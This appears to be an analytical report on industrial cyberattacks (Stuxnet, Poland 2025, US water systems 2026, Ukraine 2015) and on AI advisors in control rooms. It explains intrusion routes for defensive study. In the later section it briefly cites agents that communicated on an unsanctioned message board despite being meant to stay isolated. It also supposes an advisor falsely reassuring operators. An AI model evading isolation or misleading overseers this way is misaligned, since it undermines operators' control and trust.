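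Many retellings combine the two methods. Aanonsen, drawing on the reporter David Sanger's interviews, describes operators who watched recordings from weeks earlier while the rotors changed speed. Langner says that the recording feature belonged only to the pressure attack and would not have worked on the smaller controllers that set the speed. He is the better authority here because he worked from the code. With either method, an operator could not have learned from the screen what the machines were doing.

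The deception did not hide every sign of the attack. Langner points out that anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again. The staff could also see that centrifuges were breaking, but they had no reason to suspect sabotage because centrifuges at Natanz had always broken. The monitoring software marked each isolated machine with a grey dot, and grey dots are visible in official photographs of the control room from 2008. Langner argues that the attackers deliberately kept the damage low so that it would pass for poor reliability. Managers reportedly blamed the breakages on human error.

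### How many centrifuges, and how long a delay

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright and colleagues derived it from the inspection reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By the following February, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant, a total of 1,804 machines. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that those machines had broken.

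But the inspectors' counts of centrifuges did not show why the machines failed. Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that up to ten percent of the centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, which would be nearly 870 machines at a plant of that size. A loss of 1,000 within a few months was well above normal, but some of those centrifuges would have failed anyway. Albright and colleagues also considered whether a batch had been badly made, but they could not see why it would have taken so long to fail. They found no confirmation that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet checked for before it attacked.

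In 2010, they therefore called Stuxnet only a "reasonable explanation". By October 2011, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) stated as fact that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Other accounts give higher figures, and *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* puts the number at around 2,000. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted to software trouble with "a limited number" of centrifuges. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers were infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

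A thousand is a reasonable estimate of how many centrifuges Iran lost in that period, but a less reliable estimate of how many Stuxnet destroyed. It is little help in judging the early version, whose effects nobody has measured.

Estimates of the delay differ even more, partly because they measure different things. Langner puts the setback at two years. According to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), the institute's February 2011 follow-up report found that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion and used up scarce spares, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. That stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thinks the attack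 may even have benefited Iran on balance.

The growth of the stockpile rules out the strongest claims, such as that Stuxnet halted the programme, but the attack may still have delayed it, since Iran might have produced more otherwise. Output rose while the centrifuges were failing, but it stayed far below what the machines should have achieved.

### Does Stuxnet prove that air gaps do not work?

It is unclear how complete the air gap at Natanz was. Albright and colleagues state that its control systems had no internet connection. Symantec calls a connection unlikely, and the malware's design supports this. Infected computers that could get online reported to the attackers' servers and could receive new instructions, but each copy already contained everything needed for the sabotage. The attackers evidently expected the last computer in the chain to be unreachable over the internet. Their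 expectation doesn't establish how the network was actually connected, and as of 2010 Iran had never let the IAEA examine the plant's control equipment in detail.

Natanz had no cable to the outside, but engineers had to connect laptops to program its controllers. Any laptop that had been used elsewhere could carry malware across the air gap.

Langner concludes from this that separating networks is good in itself but insufficient, and he is "stunned" that anyone still recommends air gaps as the remedy for such an attack. He is right that a gap cannot stop a trusted visitor with an infected computer. But the slogan that air gaps do not work is a broader claim, and it leaves out the extra work the gap made for the attackers.

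Symantec estimates that the project may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. The attackers used four Windows flaws that had no fix yet and two stolen digital certificates that made their files look legitimate. They also needed the plant's design documents and a replica to test the code on. Langner thinks the replica must have been a working cascade with real uranium gas. The press has reported a cost of $1 billion to $2 billion, but SecurityWeek reports that some specialists doubt that figure.

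Not all of this expense was due to the air gap. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and the attackers would have needed the replica even if Natanz had been online. Once they knew which contractors to infect, getting past the gap may have been one of the cheaper parts. Langner warns that imitators who didn't care about disguise, or who chose a more standard target, would need far less than a government's resources.

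The air gap mainly deprived the attackers of control. They could not adjust the code on an isolated computer or find out quickly whether it had worked. Langner points out that they also could not have called off the attack, because they had no way to disable the code on an infected controller. If the controllers had been online, the attackers could have done all of this remotely.

The air gap probably also helped to expose the operation. Without a reliable courier to carry it across the gap, the later version had to spread from computer to computer, and the more widely it spread, the more likely someone was to notice it. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, discovered it in June 2010, whereas the hand-delivered version had gone unrecognised for years. Langner attributes the discovery to the later version's conspicuous Windows exploits, but those exploits were there to help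 it spread.

One successful attack cannot show how often air gaps fail. An attempt that the gap stopped would probably have left no public trace, so the known cases are mostly ones where the gap failed. Natanz does show that the place to look for a weakness is in whatever the plant needs but cannot produce itself. At Natanz, that was programming work done by people with laptops. Elsewhere it may be a software update or a vendor's remote connection, which was the route of many later intrusions.

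### What carries over to an AI advisor

Stuxnet was hostile code that crossed the barrier and acted on the controllers. An AI advisor stays outside the barrier and affects the process only by influencing what the operators believe and then do.

Stuxnet is therefore direct evidence on only one of the two questions. It shows that software can cross the barrier if people carry it. This also applies to an AI advisor installed inside the barrier, because the advisor needs a supplier, who will send updated models and engineers with laptops.

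Stuxnet's code did the damage, but it could keep doing so for months partly because operators believed the false readings on their screens and left the process alone. An AI advisor could have the same influence without any code crossing the barrier, if it wrongly reported that all was well and so kept operators from intervening. This would do harm only if something else were already wrong with the process.

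An AI advisor at Natanz might have been deceived along with the staff. If it had relied on data from the infected controllers, it would have received the same 21 seconds of normal pressure readings, and its reassurance would have added nothing to what was on the screen. It could have detected the attack only from other evidence, such as the number of centrifuges in the repair shop or sound from a microphone in the hall that wasn't connected to the controllers. Operators who want to check an advisor also need separate evidence, because a second display that uses the same data would repeat any false readings.

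Harm from an AI advisor could also be as hard to recognise as the damage at Natanz. Staff there had a ready explanation for broken centrifuges, and operators at a plant where pumps wear out every few years have a ready explanation when one wears out early. If the advisor recommended settings that were slightly too hard on the equipment, the operators might use them for months and blame the pump manufacturer.

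The comparison with an AI advisor fails because Stuxnet required no action from the operators. It worked however competent or suspicious they were, as long as they did not find it. An advisor that recommends a change needs a person to carry it out, and that person can refuse, ask a colleague or try a smaller step first. The controller's normal program is also still running when the new setpoint arrives, whereas Stuxnet had disabled that program. Stuxnet's early version had also taken over the system meant to protect the centrifuges, but bad advice by itself leaves such a system working.

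Stuxnet's attackers had to find a way to get code to people whom the plant would let in. Sending a bad recommendation through an AI advisor takes no comparable effort, because an operator who consults the advisor has already let its recommendations in. The air gap doesn't make a bad one any harder to send. The remaining protection depends on how often operators reject recommendations. We can't learn that from Natanz, because nobody there was being asked to approve anything.

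## What do breaches through vendor and remote-access links show?

Somebody had to carry Stuxnet into Natanz, but many plants now let suppliers, contractors and grid companies connect remotely, and intruders have repeatedly used those connections to reach industrial controls. One of the fullest public accounts of such a breach comes from Poland, where attackers struck the energy sector in freezing weather on December 29, 2025.

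The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team, covers attacks on wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. The team's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, adds a smaller heat and power plant. The intruder entered that plant by a route the investigators had never seen in a real attack.

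### Thirty sites lose contact

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff on site. The distribution company, which runs the regional grid, monitors and controls the substation from a control room, and maintenance staff log in from elsewhere. At every site the attackers hit, one device served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote logins. Its login service could be reached from the internet and let users in with only a password.

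CERT Polska could not determine exactly how the attackers got past these devices, because the attackers erased them as they left. Some had contained known flaws for long periods. The investigators also had information that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across many sites, so a single stolen password may have given access to many of them.

Many of the substations had divided their internal networks into segments, as official guidance recommends, but this made little difference because the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the division. A site that relies on the same device for its outer border and all its inner ones has only one barrier against attackers.

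The attackers then damaged the controllers that relay measurements and commands between the substations and the distribution companies. Grid operators lost contact with at least 30 wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

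On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They had logged in through remote-access accounts, again without needing a second proof of identity, and moved on to the plant's jump hosts. The gateway had stored the jump host's password for some users, so an intruder who logged in as one of them did not have to log in again. Security software on the plant's computers detected and blocked the wiping program.

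### A stopped turbine and a blameless contractor

The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At around seven that morning, an intruder stopped its steam turbine and the system that treats water for its industrial processes. The plant could no longer produce heat and electricity together. Its operators responded quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

Maintenance was under way at the plant, and managers assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew about other attacks that day. If this had been the only attack, the managers might never have learned the real cause. Operators at Natanz also had an ordinary explanation for their broken machines, and attacks at other plants may still be recorded as mistakes.

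The investigation took more than three months. Investigators worked backwards from the damage to a small controller inside the plant with a built-in cellular modem. The intruder had wrecked the controller before leaving, and a forensic laboratory could not recover any data from it. The investigators first suspected that someone had accidentally exposed it to the internet, but a check of Polish internet addresses ruled that out. They then learned that it held a SIM card for a private mobile network managed by the distribution company.

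From there they could reconstruct how the intruder had broken into a wind farm, taken over its cellular router and used it to enter the private network. On December 18, the intruder began searching that network for other equipment and found the heat plant's controller, which was also connected to the plant's control systems. The intruder then spent a week exploring the plant's systems, and connected to three of its PLCs on Christmas Day.

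During that week the intruder, who was already inside the network behind the plant's own firewall, tried to log in to the firewall itself. The password stopped that attempt and another three days later.

On the day of the attack, the intruder was active in the plant's network from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, so they worked for more than two hours while the intruder was still connected. They reset the locked controllers to their factory state and loaded backup copies of the programs. This shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, which might have shown what the intruder had done.

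### Why a private network was not isolated

A mobile carrier uses an access point name (APN) to decide where to send the traffic from a SIM card. Traffic from an ordinary phone goes to the internet. With a private APN, the carrier sends traffic from a company's SIM cards to a network reserved for that company, so strangers on the internet cannot reach the devices directly. This protection explains why the heat plant's controller did not appear among Polish internet addresses.

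It only keeps outsiders out, though. The distribution company needed a link between its control room and each site, but had no obvious need for links between sites. Its network still allowed any device to connect to any other, which CERT Polska describes as a misconfiguration. The heat plant therefore shared a network with wind farms it had no dealings with, and its safety depended partly on how well the wind farms' owners had secured their equipment.

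The plant had also left its side of the link weakly protected. The controller still had its factory password, and its management page was open to the whole private network. Whoever installed it may have assumed that only the distribution company would see that page.

Polish distribution companies had considered the danger of an intruder moving between networks, and they typically require grid-control messages to pass through a serial link, an older kind of connection that carries a narrow set of messages between two devices. CERT Polska said in its first report that this made it less likely that an intruder in a substation could attack the distribution company's own network. According to its second report, the wind farm had installed the required serial link, but nobody had set requirements for how staff should manage the cellular router. The router had a second, ordinary network connection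 for that purpose, which led to the part of the wind farm that the intruder controlled.

CERT Polska advises companies to treat a private mobile network as untrusted and to guard their link to it at least as strictly as a link to the corporate network. If another organisation runs the network and the company cannot check its security, the company should trust it no more than the internet. The network's manager should also block connections between devices that don't need them, and companies should include their links to the network in security tests.

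This advice could apply to many sites. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), a summary published with the second report, describes the faulty arrangement as common in Poland, based on surveys of organisations that use such networks. CERT Polska believes the arrangement is also widespread in other countries but gives no comparable survey for them.

A data diode at the heat plant would have blocked this route if the controller only had to send readings out. It would also have blocked any instructions from the distribution company. Substations at wind and solar farms must accept such instructions, so the realistic remedy there is a two-way link with tighter limits on who can use it and for what.

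The same weakness could appear in the connections that support an AI advisor. A supplier that runs one advisor for many plants may connect them all to its own network. If the supplier does not isolate the plants from each other, an intruder at the plant with the weakest security may be able to reach the others, even if the advisor never sends a command.

### Who attacked Poland?

Investigators agree that the evidence points to Russia but have differed over which group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the computers used in the attack largely overlapped with those of a group that Symantec calls Dragonfly. *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*, a Polish news article from June 2026, reports that the security company ESET attributed one of the wiping programs, with moderate confidence, to a different Russian-linked group, Sandworm. CERT Polska saw similarities to Sandworm's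 earlier tools but thought them too slight to identify the group responsible.

Governments have since sided with the first view. Britain and EU member states attribute the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, in the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The Polish government supported the accompanying EU and NATO statements in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace*, issued on July 13, 2026.

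The British announcement also claims that the attack "could have caused 500,000 citizens to lose electricity". This is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's judgment that the grid would have survived the loss of all 30 wind and solar farms. The figure is close to the number of customers who get heat from the large plant. Losing heat in midwinter would have been dangerous, but it is different from losing electricity.

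### Infected suppliers and stolen logins

Dragonfly had already used another way through plants' barriers, by infecting software from their suppliers. In 2013 and 2014, the group broke into the websites of at least three European suppliers of industrial equipment and software and replaced genuine installation files with infected ones. Engineers at the suppliers' customers downloaded and installed the files as they would any other update. Symantec reported in 2014 that one of the infected products provided remote access to PLCs, and that customers had downloaded the infected version 250 times before the supplier noticed.

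The malware, known as Havex, gathered information about the computers it reached and searched their networks for industrial equipment. It is not publicly known to have damaged a plant or cut off power. In an indictment unsealed in March 2022, US prosecutors charged three officers of FSB Centre 16 over this campaign and alleged that they and their associates had put malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and elsewhere.

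This kind of attack gets past a firewall because the customer requests the file. Staff could also carry the infected file across an air gap by hand, but the gap would then stop Havex from sending data back to the attackers, which it must do to be useful for spying.

If the attribution to Centre 16 is right, the Polish attack also shows that the group is now prepared to do more than spy. CERT Polska calls it the first publicly described destructive attack by Dragonfly. For a decade, defenders could regard the group's presence in energy companies mainly as espionage. But the access needed to spy on a control network is often much the same as the access needed to sabotage it, so the group had to do little more than decide to switch.

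The Ukrainian attack of December 23, 2015, had a much larger effect on the public, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies for up to six hours. A March 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, and the American grid industry's information-sharing centre describes how the intruders got in. Months before the attack, they emailed employees infected attachments. They used the malware to steal staff logins, then used those logins to enter the control networks through the companies' own remote-access service, which did not ask for a second proof of identity.

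They then opened circuit breakers with the operators' own software. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. The intruders also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers again from the control room and had to send crews to do it by hand.

In Ukraine, a barrier separated the office network from the control network, but the remote-access service was designed to let authorised staff through it. The equipment could not distinguish an intruder with a stolen login from those staff. The intruders' commands were also valid, since operators routinely open breakers. The attackers needed the operators' access but not their agreement, so the case doesn't show how operators would have responded if asked to open the breakers themselves.

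Ten years later, the attackers in Poland chose similar targets and also sought to slow repairs, but the public barely noticed. One reason is that the wind and solar farms could run on their own. The damaged controllers carried messages to and from the grid operator, but the turbines did not depend on those messages from minute to minute. Another reason is that the attackers did not try to interrupt generation, although CERT Polska thinks they could have.

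### Water systems with hardly any barrier

The Polish sites at least had a firewall or a private network to protect them. In July 2026, attackers found water systems in the United States with almost no such protection. A water utility's wells, pumps and towers may be many miles apart, and fitting a controller with a cellular modem lets staff connect to it without driving there. If the modem uses an ordinary internet connection with no gateway in front of it, anyone else on the internet may be able to reach the controller too.

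Minnesota's state technology agency disclosed the first wave of attacks on July 28. The attacks affected more than 30 community water systems and targeted the equipment that runs pumps, wells, water towers and sewage lift stations rather than office networks, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after our water now*. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* describes how the utilities shut down control computers and sent staff to run the equipment by hand.

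Two days later, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that at least seven states had been affected. The attackers had changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which prevented staff from monitoring them and in some cases from controlling the equipment. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure. A drop in pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

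The number of states reporting attacks soon rose to at least 12, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. But the damage stayed limited. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that water plant staff quickly isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health.

According to the FBI and EPA warning, at least one organisation found that someone had altered the programs in its controllers, after staff noticed discrepancies at several sites. This is more troubling than the lockouts, which operators notice at once. An altered program may keep running, and staff who restore a backup without checking it could load the same alteration again.

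CISA later said it had observed malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector during July, commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes this statement. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* presents this as a count of utilities, but the number of utilities may be lower because one utility can own several exposed systems. CISA also counted systems that attackers had targeted, so the total may include failed attacks.

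The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside companies had set up several of the victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who learned to exploit one could repeat the attack elsewhere. CISA warned that vendors and contractors may have installed undocumented modems that routine scans miss, and told even utilities with mature security programmes to check for them. A manager at such a utility could mistakenly believe that its pumps had no internet connection.

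After the Polish attack, American agencies advised operators to make suppliers change factory passwords, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. This is sensible because the supplier is often the last to configure a device before it goes into service, and a small utility may not employ anyone who would know to change the passwords afterwards.

The FBI and EPA suggested several kinds of isolated network for protecting cellular modems, including a private APN. Nine days later, CERT Polska published its account of an intruder who reached a heat plant through a private APN. The suggestion is still good advice for a controller exposed to the open internet, since a private APN would hide the controller from anyone scanning for targets. But a utility that follows it should ask the carrier whether devices on the network can reach each other, and should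 keep a firewall between the modem and everything else.

Attribution to Iran has become firmer since the summer, mostly outside official statements. Four days before the attacks, CISA had warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were breaking into internet-connected controllers. On August 4, the University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) noted that some intelligence officials suspected Iran but the federal government had not officially confirmed it. In NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, said the attacks appeared to be "a shot across the bow from Iran".

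Private analysts were soon less cautious about blaming Iran. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, a study from a Washington think tank, calls the attacks Iranian and says they took months to prepare. By December, Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, was attributing the earlier attacks on water utilities to CyberAv3ngers, a group that government and private experts link to Iran.

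Geller was reporting on a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. Geller's source, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, again found the group targeting control systems exposed to the internet. According to Geller, the researchers say the group has moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. This is a serious escalation if it continues, because operators rely on safety equipment when everything else has failed.

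AI may be lowering the skill that attackers need, though the evidence from these incidents is thin. CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had probably written most of the wiping script used against the Polish manufacturing company. The script had no distinctive features that could help identify its author. AI is also speeding up the discovery of software flaws, as Story and den Besten noted. Both developments should help attackers with little expertise, but a state intelligence service is not that kind of attacker. The water attackers changed settings on controllers that anyone could reach, some of them apparently without a password. Such attacks were already easy, so AI may matter more by increasing the number of people who attempt them, or by helping intruders understand an unfamiliar plant once they are inside.

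### How rare is a real air gap?

Security specialists often say that true air gaps hardly exist, and they usually cite testimony from 2011. In May of that year, Sean McGurk, who directed the Department of Homeland Security's national cybersecurity centre, told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found a control network separate from the company's business network. It had found 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

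The testimony is good evidence that companies underestimate how connected they are. It is weaker evidence about how many air gaps exist today, because it is 15 years old and the companies assessed were not a random sample. McGurk also described connections of any kind between the two networks, so a plant with one well-guarded link would have counted as connected, just like one with 250 forgotten links.

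Newer figures come from companies that scan the internet for industrial equipment. One of them, Censys, reported in November 2024 that more than 145,000 industrial control services were exposed in 175 countries, over 48,000 of them in the United States. The figures count services that respond to a scan, and one site may have several. Most owners probably never intended their equipment to be reachable from the internet.

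Internet scans can prove that many systems have no barrier, but they can't show what share of plants are isolated, because they miss both isolated plants and plants whose connections don't pass through the public internet. A clean scan therefore doesn't prove that a system has a good barrier. The Polish heat plant would have looked safe in any survey of exposed equipment, since the controller that let the intruder in had no public address.

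The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Even if each of the 100 or so targets in July belonged to a different utility, fewer than one utility in a thousand was targeted. The attackers may have stopped once they had made their point, or they may have been looking for only a few models of controller. The FBI and EPA had seen attacks on only two models, both from the same manufacturer. NPR reports that the attacks also had victims outside the water sector, because other operators use the same technology.

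Complete isolation seems to be unusual, so a plant should probably have to demonstrate it before anyone relies on it. Separation can still be useful. In these incidents, the barriers that operators had maintained generally worked, and the intruders got in by going around them or by using logins that the barriers were built to accept.

The Polish reports include cases where defenses held. Two attempts to log in to the heat plant's firewall failed. At some wind and solar farms, the operator's computer had a different password from the usual one, and the attackers failed to get into it and left it undamaged. CERT Polska reports no intrusion into the distribution companies' own control systems, which is at least consistent with its view that the serial links reduced that risk. These were not controlled tests, and the attackers may not have tried very hard to reach the distribution companies.

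Separation also slows attackers down. The intruder in Poland spent a week exploring the heat plant after first going through a wind farm, while the water attackers hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota in about two days. The delay gives defenders a chance to notice an intruder, but only if someone is monitoring the network, and the heat plant's staff evidently noticed nothing during that week.

Once an intruder had reached the controls, the outcome depended more on how well the site could manage without its network. The FBI and EPA say that how badly a water utility suffered depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand, and the Polish wind farms kept turning although nobody could control them. But a utility that automated its pumps to save on staff may not have enough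 people to run them by hand for weeks. The FBI and EPA therefore advise utilities to keep practising manual operation.

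## Where do AI advisors sit in control rooms today?

Companies have installed AI advisors on both sides of the barriers between plants and other networks. Some run on the control system itself. Others run on an office network or in a supplier's data centre and work from copies of the plant's data. How much a barrier can restrict an advisor depends on which side the model is on and whether it can only give advice or can also act.

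The barrier can keep a model outside it that only gives advice away from the equipment, but not away from the operators. A model outside that also acts needs a path inward, such as the inward diode that carries setpoints from the cloud optimisation program. A model inside that only gives advice shares a network with the controls, and its permissions keep it from using them. A model inside that may act is effectively part of the control system.

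### Forecasts, answers and actions

The term "AI advisor" covers several kinds of software that fail in different ways. A predictive model learns from a plant's past readings and estimates something specific, such as whether steam pressure will drop in the next 15 minutes. Engineers can compare each forecast with what happened. The model tends to lose accuracy when the plant changes, because the readings it learned from no longer resemble the current ones.

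A large language model learns from text and answers questions in ordinary language. An operator might ask it which procedure applies to a failed pump, or what an unfamiliar alarm means. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Explanations are also harder to score than forecasts.

An AI agent uses a model to choose a series of steps and the software tools to carry them out. The tools may let it search a database, edit a record or, if it has permission, send a setpoint. Developers can misjudge how well they have isolated such agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

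Predictive models typically run at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, according to December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners. But the kind of model does not determine what it is allowed to do. In Switzerland, a forecasting and optimisation tool activates power reserves by itself, while a group of AI agents in California handles paperwork.

### Why the network edge doesn't matter to a model inside it

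If a model runs on the control system, the plant's readings reach it and its advice reaches the operator's screen without passing through a firewall or diode at the network's edge. A diode that only lets data out would stop the supplier from adjusting the model remotely, but would not stop the installed model from sending a command to a pump.

Only a safeguard inside the plant could limit what the model can change. The model's account might be able to read values but not write them, a firewall might separate it from the controllers, or a PLC might reject any setpoint outside a fixed range. These measures can work well, but most are software settings that an administrator can change, so they give less assurance than a diode.

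Plants have good reasons to run a model inside their own network. The model gets fresh data, keeps working if the outside connection fails, and doesn't have to send the plant's data to a supplier. The German electrical engineering association VDE (2026) describes GridCompanion, an assistant for grid control rooms from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST. It runs entirely on the grid operator's local infrastructure, without a cloud connection. It helps staff with their analyses but does not intervene in the grid.

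In the United States, security rules also encourage local models. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a presentation from a national laboratory, lists "No cloud" among the hurdles to using AI in grid operations and links it to utilities' respect for NERC's standards. The laboratory's own alarm assistant runs its model on the premises.

Keeping control systems off outside networks can lead plants to run AI inside those systems. A local model protects the plant's secrets because its data need not leave the site. It does less to protect the equipment, since there may no longer be a network barrier between the model and the controls. "Local" can also mean a server on the office network, so a buyer should ask which network the model will run on and what its account can write to.

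### The Port Arthur pilot

In October 2024, TotalEnergies began piloting an AI advisor, Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. According to Honeywell (2025), the assistant is built on the company's distributed control system. Such a system consists of the controllers and operator screens that run a single plant, much as SCADA runs equipment spread over long distances.

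The pilot covers the delayed coker, a unit that heats the heaviest part of crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. When the boilers falter and steam pressure drops, the unit's steam-driven compressor can trip, which shuts down the unit and forces the refinery to burn off gas. Operators can often prevent this by cutting off less important equipment, but they had too little time to choose which.

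The advisor takes readings from the control system and warns operators when a dip is coming. The operators then decide what to shut off and do it themselves. In November 2025, Honeywell announced that the pilot had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) gives the target as 10 to 15 minutes. Neither account reports how many dips the model missed or how many false warnings it gave. The forecasts show that the model can give useful notice, but without those figures it is unclear how far operators should rely on it.

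Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, presented fuller results at a Honeywell conference in June 2026. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports them by task.

| Task | Reported result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Predict dips in steam pressure | Warnings 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before; accuracy "increased by 85%" | The trial closed after a year |
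| Predict when coke drums will be ready to switch | 75 percent accuracy | TotalEnergies did not keep it |
| Predict when heater tubes will need cleaning | About 75 percent accuracy | Klein sees strong potential for scheduling |
| Suggest responses to alarms | No accuracy figure | Operators are using it in an extended evaluation |

All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, which developed the pilot together, rather than from an independent test.

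The steam figure is also ambiguous. If accuracy rose by 85 percent of its earlier value, the first version was at most about 54 percent accurate, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Klein called the first version's accuracy "reasonable", so he may have meant that accuracy rose to 85 percent. Even then, it would matter how the engineers counted, because pressure dips are rare and a model that never gave a warning would be right about most hours of the year. An operator needs to know what share of dips the model catches and what share of its warnings are false.

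The refinery's models for drum switching and heater cleaning scored about the same on accuracy, but TotalEnergies kept the heater model and dropped the other because drum switching also depends on conditions that the model did not cover. The heater model has had little live testing. Each cleaning cycle lasts about a month and testing began in July 2025, so by June 2026 testing could have covered only about a dozen cycles.

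The alarm guidance draws on past alarms, earlier responses and plant diagrams to suggest what worked before. AI models do the analysis offline, and TotalEnergies' own experts validated and approved the guidance, which covers more than 300 of the coker's data points. An operator who follows it is therefore relying partly on colleagues who checked it in advance, which nobody can do with a live steam warning. Klein said the guidance was most valuable to newer operators.

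Klein also said that operators had acted on "at least two" of the AI's steam warnings. This is one of the few public figures on whether control room staff use an AI system's advice, but it is a minimum, and it does not give a rate without the total number of warnings. In the account from November 2025, advance notice of five dips enabled operators to cut non-critical processes and prevent shutdowns, which gives the impression of more frequent use.

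The pilot puts a model inside the barrier but leaves the actions to people. That may change, because Honeywell presents the project as a way to speed up the "shift to industrial autonomy", and the advisor is already on the system that an autonomous version would need to control.

### Grid control rooms

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses an advisor called GridOptions to deal with congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can often relieve a line by changing the connections inside substations so that power takes another route. This costs much less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many possible combinations for a person to examine.

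*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version of the tool that covers nine substations in one part of the grid. It uses TenneT's operational grid models and its power forecasts for the next day. For each possible arrangement of the substations, it calculates the flows with everything working and with individual components out of service. It then assembles schedules for the whole day that balance relieving the lines and limiting the number of switching operations differently. Operators compare these schedules on a web dashboard. Relatively simple schedules often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

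TenneT's researchers call this tool AI, but its first version searches by calculation, without a model trained on past data. They mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up. The tool can still give bad advice if the forecasts are wrong, but it will not invent a procedure as a language model might.

Calculating new schedules every day took too long, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar one before using it. TenneT therefore deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist of schedules, which staff update about once a month after reviewing new ones with the operators. The tool can't propose new schedules between updates, but operators have already had a chance to examine any schedule it recommends.

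People still make every decision and carry out every action, according to *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025). The tool had eight users at the time, all senior operators. Their trust in AI decision support averaged 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate.

For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) spent two half-shifts observing a TenneT control room. Operators compared options from a software tool with their own judgement and were always the ones "pressing the button". Koster also saw a senior operator have to search several separate systems for the cause of an overload that the forecasts had not predicted. An advisor that starts from the same forecasts would probably have missed the overload too.

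Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, first used a tool called the Optimizer as an advisor and later let it act. When generation and consumption diverge, Swissgrid has to activate reserve power, called control energy, to keep the grid stable. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a company account, the Optimizer initially recommended which reserves to use. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid raised the usage rate by bringing in interns to help in the control centre.

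Between January and May 2025, the company put an automatic version into operation. This version forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them itself. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the results. Google also moved from advice to automatic control in its data center cooling.

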